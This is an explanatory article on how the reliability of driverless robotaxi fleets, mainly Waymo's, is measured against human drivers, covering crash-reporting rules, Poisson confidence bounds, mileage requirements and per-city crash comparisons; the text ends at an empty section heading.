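# What self-driving fleet data shows about learned systems reaching very high reliability

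## Driverless fleets and how their reliability is counted

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, carries passengers on public roads with nobody at the controls. The software that drives it is a learned system, meaning that its main behaviour comes from models trained on data, even if some of its code is hand-written. Companies in the United States and China now run thousands of these cars. American regulators require the companies to report crashes, so the fleets have produced the largest public record of a learned system doing a dangerous job without a driver to correct it.

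That record bears on whether learned systems can handle rare events better than people do. A learned system learns most from situations that are common in its training data and least from those that hardly appear there, and the crashes that matter most are rare even for human drivers. If driverless cars can still beat people on these events, the next question is what that implies for other learned systems, such as AI agents, which are general models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Both answers depend on what counts as a failure and how much driving the count covers.

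### Levels of automation

Engineers grade automation on a scale from the standards body SAE International. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, gives the official American wording in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A Level 1 car helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 car handles both at once, but the human must stay fully engaged. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in some circumstances, and the human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, it does all the driving within set limits and needs nobody ready to take over. At Level 5, it does so without those limits. NHTSA calls Levels 1 and 2 driver assistance and uses "automated driving system" only for Levels 3 to 5.

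Most driving automation that people can buy today is Level 2. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, gives General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise as examples. Level 3 cars are very rare, robotaxis are Level 4, and Level 5 cars do not exist.

A Level 4 car is limited to the places, roads, weather and hours in which its company lets it drive, which the industry calls its "operational design domain". These limits change. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo, the largest American operator, from the state's freeways because its cars kept driving into construction zones. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company then paused freeway rides in every market while its cars kept driving on surface streets. A reliability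 figure for such a fleet applies only to the driving that the company or the state currently allows.

A car's crash record measures the software's own reliability only if the car has no human supervisor. In a supervised car, the record measures the software and the human together. The pair can do better than the software alone, because the human may brake in time to prevent a crash when the software makes a mistake. The pair can also do worse because, as IIHS notes, watching a machine drive is monotonous, attention fades, and many drivers trust the system too much. Counting the supervisor's interventions doesn't isolate the software's reliability either, because nobody knows how many prevented a crash and how many happened only because the supervisor was nervous.

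The relevant unit is therefore rider-only miles, meaning miles driven with no human driver in the car or steering it remotely, whether or not a passenger is aboard. Of 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS judged serious enough for a police report, 25 happened under human supervision, so excluding supervised driving changes the crash count.

### The fleets in late 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, provides more than half a million trips a week, Popa reports. It has roughly 4,000 cars and reportedly wants five times as many within fourteen months, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. It operated in 14 cities at the start of September, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, and in 15 metropolitan areas by late October, according to Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its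 Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. In China, the search company Baidu runs Apollo Go, which covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter and more than 390 million in total, across 30 cities, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. Not all of those cities have driverless service. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reports that they range from road testing to full service, and that commercial rides in Wuhan, Baidu's showcase, stopped after many cars halted abnormally in late March. Pony AI, a Chinese rival, had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). A third Chinese company, WeRide, had over 1,800 vehicles in 13 countries at the end of July, according to Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026).

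Most of the strong evidence about driverless cars comes from one fleet, Waymo's. IIHS found that among the companies that report crashes in the United States, only Waymo also publishes its driverless mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo had logged 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026.

### Learned parts and written parts

Trained models use data from cameras and other sensors to identify the road and its users, predict what those users will do next, and increasingly choose the car's path. Programmers write much of the rest by hand, including the code that turns the chosen path into steering and braking, the boundaries of the service area, checks that can reject a planned path, and routines for pulling over when something breaks. The division between learned and hand-written parts varies by company.

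Pony AI says it trains its driving system in two stages. Pretraining builds basic driving skill. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and adjusts to the results, then takes place in simulation across many complicated scenes. The company holds that only this second stage gets the model past the limits of human driving data and deals with the long tail, the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. The company is addressing its investors here, but the long tail is a real problem. If there are 10,000 kinds of odd event and each occurs once in ten million miles, a car meets some odd event every thousand miles on average, though it may never meet the same kind twice.

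A crash record covers the whole car, including any hand-written checks on the learned model. If a check stops a bad plan from the model, the mile still counts as crash-free. The record can therefore show that a service built around a learned model is safe without showing that the model alone would be.

### Reliable per what?

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of activity in which they could have happened. Engineers often count reliability in nines, with each additional nine meaning a tenfold cut in the failure rate, as in going from 99% to 99.9% success. But "99.9% reliable" is incomplete because it doesn't specify the activity being measured.

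Waymo's driving in California shows how much that matters. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the company's filings with the state's utilities commission to report 4.08 million rides, 33.3 million miles and 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026. Any contact, however minor, counts as a collision. The table expresses the 201 collisions in three units. The last row uses round numbers for illustration, assuming that a car revises its plan ten times a second and averages 15 miles an hour, which makes 2,400 decisions a mile.

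| Counted per | One collision in | Success rate | Collisions in the quarter at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride | 20,300 rides | 99.995% | 4,080 |
| Mile | 166,000 miles | 99.9994% | 33,300 |
| Decision | 400 million decisions | 99.99999975% | 80 million |

The same cars on the same roads have a little over four nines of reliability per ride, five per mile and eight and a half per decision. If each step fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* steps all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to 1 − *np* when *np* is small. A mile involves 2,400 decisions, so reliability per mile is about 3.4 nines lower than reliability per decision. At 99.9% reliability per decision, the cars would average more than two collisions per mile.

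Independence is a poor assumption here, though. A car that misreads a barrier will probably misread it again a tenth of a second later, so the figure per decision is calculated rather than observed. Miles can be observed, but a company can lower its collisions per mile by driving more empty miles, and in that quarter 47.9% of Waymo's California miles had no rider aboard. Hubbard checked for this and found that collisions per ride had also fallen, by roughly 29% from the previous quarter.

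Measured reliability depends as much on which events count as failures as on the unit used. Waymo's remote assistance staff respond to requests from its cars but do not steer them. Its California cars stopped for their help 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times per hundred rides. Counting those stops as failures gives about one and a half nines per ride, while counting collisions gives more than four. The stops matter to someone who wants to know whether the cars can do without people, but not to a passenger worried about getting hurt.

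### The human benchmark

Showing that a fleet crashes less often than people do requires a human benchmark, the estimated crash rate of human drivers in the same area. Waymo says its researchers build theirs from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where the robotaxis work, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where the robotaxis drive most. They also adjust the rate of injury crashes upward, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of such crashes are never reported to police.

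By this method, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so comparison with a national average would make a fleet look safer than it is in Phoenix and less safe than it is in San Francisco. The benchmark is not adjusted for some factors, such as time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour. It also covers all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so it is easier to beat than a benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be.

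Crash rates are often compared wrongly because some count crashes and others count the vehicles involved. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100. In 2022, Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles, and police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet operator counts its own vehicles in crashes, so a fleet with a rate of 3.3 is exactly as safe as human drivers but looks far more dangerous when compared with the national 1.9. "Incidents per million miles" should therefore always mean the number of fleet vehicles in crashes of a given kind, regardless of fault, divided by millions of miles driven, with the human figure counted the same way.

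### From a scrape to a death

Crashes can be roughly ranked by severity, and the lowest level includes any contact. Waymo estimates that 41% of the crashes it reports to the federal regulator, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Human drivers have these minor crashes too, but no one counts them reliably.

The next category is crashes serious enough for a police report. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them. This took some judgement calls. For example, they always treated an airbag deployment as reason to report, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. Human drivers also fail to report about half of their crashes, so the rates for both automated cars and human drivers are uncertain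 at this level.

Counts of more severe crashes are more reliable. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 3.77 any-injury crashes per million miles, meaning crashes in which any person reports being hurt, even slightly. They have 1.61 crashes per million miles in which an airbag deploys in any vehicle. These categories are not strictly ordered by severity, since a car can injure a cyclist without setting off an airbag, but whether an airbag deployed doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Serious-injury crashes, in which someone is badly hurt or killed, occur 0.21 times per million miles, or once in nearly five million miles. Deaths alone are rarer, at roughly one per hundred million miles nationwide.

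Human drivers already avoid serious harm with between six and seven nines of reliability per mile. Evidence about serious harm also builds up most slowly. A fleet has hundreds of scrapes to study for each serious injury, but nobody can compare them with human drivers' scrapes.

### The federal crash-reporting order

Most of the American data comes from reports required by NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021. The order applies to the companies it names, 106 at the last count. They must report a crash involving an automated driving system if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies currently have five days to report a crash if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle is towed. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report. An allegation is enough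 to require a report, and fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

"Crash" here means any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage or injury, including cases where the driverless car touched nothing but may have contributed to someone else's collision. When Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, it leaves out those cases and crashes into its properly parked cars, because police data do not count such vehicles either. This makes the comparison consistent, but the headline rates therefore omit crashes that a robotaxi provokes between two other cars.

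In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor crashes. Before then companies had to report almost everything, and IIHS gives the example of a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Now a crash with only property damage needs a report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if the automated car was the only vehicle involved, or if it struck another vehicle or object. A crash no longer needs a report if another driver hits the robotaxi, the damage is under $1,000, and nobody goes to hospital, according to the law firm Sidley's note *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA made the change to filter out the many incidents in which someone ran into a stationary car, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). A fall in total reports after June 2025 is therefore not evidence of safer driving. Counts of injuries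 and airbag deployments are much more comparable before and after the change.

NHTSA designed its crash-reporting order to catch defects early and does not present it as a way to rate companies' safety. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company may have more crashes on file because it runs more cars over many more miles, and the agency declined this year to add fleet mileage to the reports. Calculating a crash rate therefore requires mileage from another source, which for driverless cars in the United States means whatever Waymo chooses to publish.

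## How many miles it takes to show that rare crashes are rare

A fleet that drives a million miles without hurting anyone may be very safe or just lucky. To tell which, we need to know how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers would have had nearly four crashes with an injury, so a million miles without one is some evidence of safe driving. The expected number of deaths with human drivers is only about 0.01, so a million miles without a death is almost no evidence about the fleet's death rate.

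### Zero crashes and the rule of three

Statisticians usually model crashes as a Poisson process. This assumes that every mile carries the same small chance of a crash, and that a crash on one mile doesn't change the chance on any other. If the crash rate is *λ* per mile, a fleet that drives *n* miles should expect *λn* crashes, and the probability of having exactly *k* of them is

P(*k*) = exp(−*λn*) × (*λn*)ᵏ ÷ *k*!

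For *k* = 0 this reduces to exp(−*λn*). The highest crash rate still plausible after *n* miles without a crash is the one that makes this probability 5%. Solving for *λ* gives *λn* = −ln(0.05) ≈ 2.996, or *λ* ≈ 3/*n*. At any higher rate, the fleet would have had less than a 5% chance of avoiding a crash. Zero crashes in *n* miles therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n*. The bound can still be wrong, but over repeated use this method gives a wrong bound at most 5% of the time.

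Multiplying the success rates of individual miles gives the same rule, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is almost exactly exp(−*np*) when *p* is tiny. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) derives the rule for kilometres and notes that the two versions differ only because two fatal crashes could happen in the same kilometre.

In *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues found no reported injuries in Waymo's first million rider-only miles, which its cars drove in parts of California and Arizona. By the rule of three, this put the injury rate below 3 per million miles with 95% confidence. But by Waymo's current benchmark, drivers in Phoenix have only 1.95 any-injury crashes per million miles. Cars with the same rate would have had a 14% chance of driving a million miles without an injury crash, so Waymo's record could not show that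 its cars were safer than drivers in Phoenix.

### The RAND calculation

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to deaths. In 2013 American roads had 32,719 deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time, Google's self-driving fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles since 2009, with trained operators at the wheel.

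The 275 million miles are a best case, because they would be enough only if nobody died. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure a fleet's death rate to within 20%. The relative error of a Poisson count is about 1.96/√*x* at 95% confidence, where *x* is the number of events, so an error of 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have that many. It takes even more miles to show that a fleet is safer than people if its true death rate is only 20% lower than theirs. The table gives their results at 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement.

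| What the miles have to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

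The number of miles needed depends heavily on the size of the improvement. For a fleet whose death rate is only 5% below the human one, the 11 billion miles rise to 215 billion. Large improvements and differences in common events take far fewer miles to detect. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles with operators aboard gave enough data to detect moderate to large differences in the two mildest of its four severity classes.

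*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives a much smaller figure for deaths. It estimates that 30 million miles are needed to show that a fleet matches human drivers. It assumes one fatal accident per million hours of human driving, which at 30 miles an hour is about three times RAND's death rate. It also uses only enough miles to expect one fatal accident at that rate, whereas the rule of three uses enough to expect three. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 37% chance of covering that distance without a fatal accident. The paper itself proves that a test of this length cannot reliably distinguish a system with a small accident rate from one that never has accidents, so 30 million miles is better read as too short a distance. For cars a thousand times safer than people, the same reasoning gives 30 billion miles.

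Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release, and would need other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies. They were right that test-driving would not provide the evidence before release. Waymo got most of its miles by running a taxi service, so the evidence about rare crashes came after the cars were already carrying passengers.

### Why deaths are still too few to compare

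Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, just short of RAND's 275 million. That doesn't mean the fleet has nearly passed the test, because people have died in crashes involving its cars. On 19 January 2025, one person died in a San Francisco crash involving several vehicles, including a Tesla and a Waymo, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*. That September, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it turned off the road to park, was thrown in front of another car, and died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. A third death came in August 2026, after the period the mileage covers. A car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports.

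That makes at least two deaths in 271.3 million miles. None of these descriptions suggests that the Waymo caused the crash, but the human figures also include crashes where the driver was blameless, so a fair comparison has to include both deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three over the same distance. A fleet with exactly that rate would have had two or fewer 43% of the time. The 95% interval for the Waymo fleet's rate, based on two deaths, runs from 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, so the true rate could be less than a tenth of the human rate or more than double it.

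Even with no deaths, the fleet would have fallen slightly short of showing with 95% confidence that it beats the national rate, because a fleet only as safe as human drivers had a 5.2% chance of getting this far without one. With two deaths already, it would have to reach about 580 million miles before a third to show this. The total was 170.7 million at the end of 2025, according to an earlier Waymo release, so the fleet adds roughly 100 million miles every six months. At that pace, it would need another year and a half to reach 580 million.

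The national rate is also a crude standard because it counts people killed, while a fleet's record counts vehicles in crashes, and because it includes freeways, trucks and motorcycles. *High resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks* provides a closer comparison, the rate at which passenger vehicles are involved in fatal crashes in each of 50 American urban areas, including crashes that kill someone outside the vehicle. Using local rates could noticeably raise or lower the expected three deaths. Waymo says it will compare deaths separately once it has enough miles to detect a difference. Until then it includes them in its "serious injury or worse" category. If it counted only serious injuries, a system that killed people but seldom injured them badly would look safe.

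### Three serious crashes where 58 were likely

Serious-injury crashes are about twenty times as common as deaths, and Waymo has driven enough miles to compare its rate of these crashes with that of human drivers. It reports 95% fewer than the human benchmark, or 55 fewer over the whole distance. These figures imply that Waymo had about 3 serious-injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

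With only three events, the usual approximation of plus or minus two standard deviations breaks down, but an exact Poisson interval avoids it. The interval's upper end, 8.77, is the expected number of crashes at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end, 0.62, is the expected number at which three or more would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing by the mileage gives a rate between 0.002 and 0.032 serious-injury crashes per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers. The data are therefore compatible with any reduction from 85% to 99%. If the fleet crashed at the human rate, it would have three or fewer such crashes about twice in 10²¹ tries, so the data are not compatible with equal rates.

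The fleet's rate is thus uncertain by a factor of fourteen, but the direction of its difference from the human rate is not in doubt. The estimate is more precise for more common crashes. The published figures imply about 182 any-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,023, so the interval around the 82% reduction is only about 79% to 85%.

These calculations treat the human crash rate as exact, although it is an estimate. Human drivers cover so many more miles that chance variation in their crashes hardly matters. Waymo illustrates this with an earlier comparison, in which its cars had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, a rate 71% below a benchmark based on 17.8 billion miles of human driving. The difference would still have been statistically significant if the benchmark had used only 10 million miles. Beyond about 100 million, more human miles barely changed the confidence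 interval.

The count of three serious crashes may be too low. To match the method behind the human figures, Waymo (2025) takes injury severity from police reports, which it obtains through public records requests. If a report doesn't arrive before publication, the company marks the severity as "unknown". In June 2026 a speeding SUV in Scottsdale hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries, according to the federal report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Whether such a crash enters the total depends on what the police wrote down. Even with ten serious crashes instead of three, the upper end of the interval would be 18.4, still 68% below the expected 58.

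The evidence is much weaker for individual cities. The next table uses Waymo's published rates to estimate the expected and actual numbers of serious-injury crashes in each one. The last column gives the probability of seeing so few crashes if the cars were exactly as dangerous as local drivers.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Expected | Actual | Probability by luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | under one in a billion |
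| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.08% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | under 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

Waymo's charts show a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is strong evidence of a large improvement in Los Angeles, borderline evidence in Austin, and little evidence in Atlanta. But Atlanta already has enough miles to show a reduction in more common crashes. In an earlier update covering 5.4 million miles there, Waymo reported statistically significant reductions of 94% in airbag crashes and 86% in injury crashes, even though human drivers would have had only 1.2 serious crashes over that distance.

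All these intervals account only for chance variation in the number of crashes. If the human benchmark is too high or too low, the comparison will be wrong, and more miles will narrow the interval without correcting the error.

### Rates converted to nines

If the new crash rate is a fraction *f* of the old one, the gain in nines is −log₁₀(*f*). An 82% cut leaves 18% of the crashes, so the gain is −log₁₀(0.18), or about 0.75 nines. A 95% cut leaves 5% of the crashes, a gain of 1.3 nines. The same formula converts a crash rate per mile into nines per mile.

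| Outcome | Human drivers, nines per mile | Waymo, nines per mile | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-injury crash | 5.4 | 6.2 | 0.75 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 5.8 | 6.5 | 0.74 |
| Serious-injury crash | 6.7 | 8.0 | 1.3 |

Because the serious-injury figure rests on three crashes, its gain could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2 nines.

Logarithms also avoid the mistake of treating equal gains in miles per crash as equal reductions in crashes. The *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommended practices for studies of this kind, compares two cars that each go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than their benchmarks. The first goes 1 million miles against a benchmark of 750,000, so it has 25% fewer crashes per mile, a gain of 0.12 nines. The second goes 500,000 miles against a benchmark of 250,000, so it has 50% fewer, a gain of 0.3 nines.

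Most of the improvement needed to reach Waymo's present reliability was needed just to match human drivers. A prototype that injures someone once every 1,000 miles would be about 265 times as dangerous as a human driver. Yet at 15 miles a ride, a passenger could take more than 60 rides before expecting an injury, and might well think that the car drives fine. The prototype would need another 2.4 nines of reliability to match human drivers, and then only 0.75 more to match Waymo.

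The exact proportion depends on the unit, since a longer unit of driving means fewer nines. Over 10,000 miles, roughly a year of driving, human drivers have 1.4 nines of reliability against injury crashes. Waymo's gain is still about 0.75 nines, so the human level remains the larger part. But nines measure ratios of failure rates, not the difficulty of each improvement, so the last three quarters of a nine could have taken more work than the two before.

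### One record, many software versions

The Poisson calculations above use one crash rate for the whole fleet, but the fleet's software and hardware have changed over time, so it has never had a single rate. Its driverless record goes back to 2020 and covers many software releases. Waymo's crash reports from this summer involve both the Jaguar I-Pace and a newer model, the Zeekr RT, which appears in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash*.

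Miles from different software versions can be pooled even if each version has its own crash rate. The total number of crashes still follows a Poisson distribution, and the pooled rate estimates the average across versions, weighted by the miles each one drove. But passengers ride with the current version, whose rate may be higher or lower than that average.

Suppose that a new release has driven 5 million miles without a serious-injury crash. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6 such crashes per million miles, almost three times the human rate of 0.21. That record alone is not enough to show that the release is better than people at avoiding serious injuries. If it were no better than a human driver, we would expect about one serious crash over that distance, which would raise the pooled total from three to four, too small a change to cause alarm.

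Waymo answers that recent miles dominate the pool because the fleet has grown so fast. The total was 127 million in September 2025, according to Understanding AI, so about half of all the miles date from the nine months after that. The company adds that splitting its miles into smaller portions would make real differences harder to detect. It also notes that IIHS and PARTS, a research consortium, often group several manufacturers' systems to measure the overall effect of a technology such as automatic emergency braking or lane-departure prevention. This is a fair defence of pooling as a way to find out whether a technology has reduced crashes, but it offers less reassurance about the next release, because an average across many carmakers' braking systems is not meant to certify any one of them. Waymo accepts this distinction and relies on testing before each release to assess new software.

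Waymo's fleet now drives nearly 4 million miles a week, so it takes less time than it used to to show that rare crashes are rare. If every car ran the same version, about four weeks without a serious-injury crash would be enough to show that this version has fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. For crashes with injuries of any severity, one week is enough, because human drivers would have about 15 over the same distance and Waymo's cars have two or three.

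Noticing that a new version is worse than the previous one is much harder. If an update doubled Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes, the cars would still be far safer than human drivers, and Waymo would need about 900 million miles of driving to have a good chance of detecting the change. A doubling of all injury crashes would show up within about 15 million miles, or four weeks. Minor crashes can therefore serve as an early warning, but only for faults that also cause minor crashes. They would not reveal an error that appears once in 50 million miles and is usually fatal.

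Another reply is to carry earlier evidence over to each new version. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reworks the RAND problem in Bayesian terms, starting from how confident the engineers already are that the car meets its safety goal. As a simplified example, suppose that a car's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or equal to it, and that earlier evidence makes the lower rate 90% likely. The odds in favour of the lower rate are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each death-free mile raises the odds slightly, and 76 million of them are enough to reach 19 to 1. If the two rates start out equally likely, it takes 300 million.

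Earlier versions can supply some of that initial confidence if the new one resembles them and release tests catch most regressions. But the conclusion then depends on a judgement that we can't check from the miles driven. One researcher who revisited RAND's problem this way writes in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that later work extends the reasoning to changes in the car or its use, but that strong claims remain hard to prove.

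These methods, Bayesian or not, count miles as separate trials, but in a shared failure every copy of the same software fails at once. When Baidu's cars stopped across Wuhan this spring, several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI. Those crashes had a common cause, so they were not independent events. If a bad update can trigger a shared failure, the relevant *n* in the rule of three is the number of updates, no matter how far the cars drive between them. A company that has released 100 updates without a fleet-wide disaster has shown, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of one is below about 3% per update.

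## Crash rates of driverless cars against human drivers

A comparison of crash rates divides crashes by miles driven, for the fleet and for human drivers. Most of the disagreement is about which crashes and whose miles to use. Robotaxis and human drivers do not drive randomly assigned trips, so part of any difference in their crash rates may come from where and when each group drives.

Two research teams, one at Waymo and one at IIHS, have compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers across several cities. The IIHS team used its own rules for selecting crashes and a different group of human drivers.

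### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo (2026) released its latest figures, which cover 271.3 million rider-only miles, on 24 September. It reports 0.67 any-injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. It also reports 82% fewer airbag crashes (0.29 per million miles against 1.61) and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes.

| Area | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Same, human drivers | Difference | Airbag crashes per million miles, Waymo | Same, human drivers | Difference |
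|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | 0.30 | 1.32 | −77% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | 0.32 | 1.93 | −84% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | 0.28 | 1.23 | −77% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | 0.24 | 2.32 | −90% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | 0.23 | 2.77 | −92% |

The robotaxis' injury rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 across cities, while the human rate varies more than threefold. The percentage reductions therefore differ between cities mostly because the human benchmark does. San Francisco has the most influence on the total because it has 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the whole distance. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 73%, and the reduction in airbag crashes would barely change, at 81%.

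An airbag in the Waymo itself deployed only 0.05 times per million miles, so in about five out of six of the fleet's airbag crashes, only other vehicles' airbags deployed, compared with about one in three for human drivers. Frontal airbags mostly deploy in a car that runs into something, which suggests that the Waymo was seldom the car that did so.

### Intersections and rear-end crashes

The reduction varies widely by type of crash. The next table compares the number of crashes Waymo's cars had over 271.3 million miles with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

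| Crash type | Injury crashes, human drivers | Injury crashes, Waymo | Difference | Airbag crashes, human drivers | Airbag crashes, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% | 241 | 12 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% | 57 | 34 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | – | – |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% | 54 | 0 |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% | 23 | 3 |
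| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | – | – |
| Secondary (follows an earlier crash) | 55 | 23 | −59% | 30 | 19 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% | – | – |

Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, in which one vehicle runs into the back of another. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of human drivers'. Excluding front-to-rear crashes, Waymo's cars had 89% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

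A car has more control over whether it hits the vehicle in front than over whether the vehicle behind hits it. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) tested whether this explains the pattern by comparing the federal reports on driverless crashes with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. In rear-end crashes with at least a minor injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. For human drivers the ratio is one to one, because every such crash has one car that hits and one that gets hit.

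If the same ratio holds for Waymo's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in about 78 of them. Human drivers would have been hit from behind in about half of their 169, or 85. On this estimate, Waymo's cars are rear-ended in injury crashes almost as often as human-driven cars are. Nearly all of the 48% reduction would then come from Waymo's cars running into others less often.

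Jang also had a language model sort the crash descriptions by type, to see whether the mix of crashes differs between driverless cars and human drivers. This method needs no mileage data, so it covers every company that files reports, but it cannot show how often the cars crash. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. Crashes in which one car turned across another's path also made up a much smaller share, 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. The single-vehicle result is more reliable, because the model tended to put too many crashes in that category. For turning crashes, the coded fields in the federal reports allow only a loose check on the model's labels, and under one of Jang's weightings that check does not rule out equal shares. Both results agree with Waymo's much larger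 reductions for these types.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

To give more weight to the places where its cars drive most, Waymo divides each area into small map cells and multiplies the human crash rate in each cell by the share of its own miles driven there:

benchmark = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

Here *rᵢ* is the human crash rate in cell *i*, and *wᵢ* is the share of Waymo's miles in that cell. Suppose human drivers do half their miles downtown, where they have 6 crashes per million miles, and half in suburbs, where they have 2. Their average is 4. If Waymo's robotaxis do 90% of their miles downtown and the rest in suburbs, their benchmark is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6.

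Dividing the police figure by 0.68 to correct for unreported injury crashes raises it by 47%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes. Human drivers probably fail to report some of these too, so their true rate for such crashes may be higher than the benchmark.

The comparison does not adjust for time of day, which probably makes Waymo's record look worse. Crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo says in Autonomous Vehicle International that the share of its miles driven overnight is about four times that of the average human driver.

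### Whether the advantage held as the fleet grew

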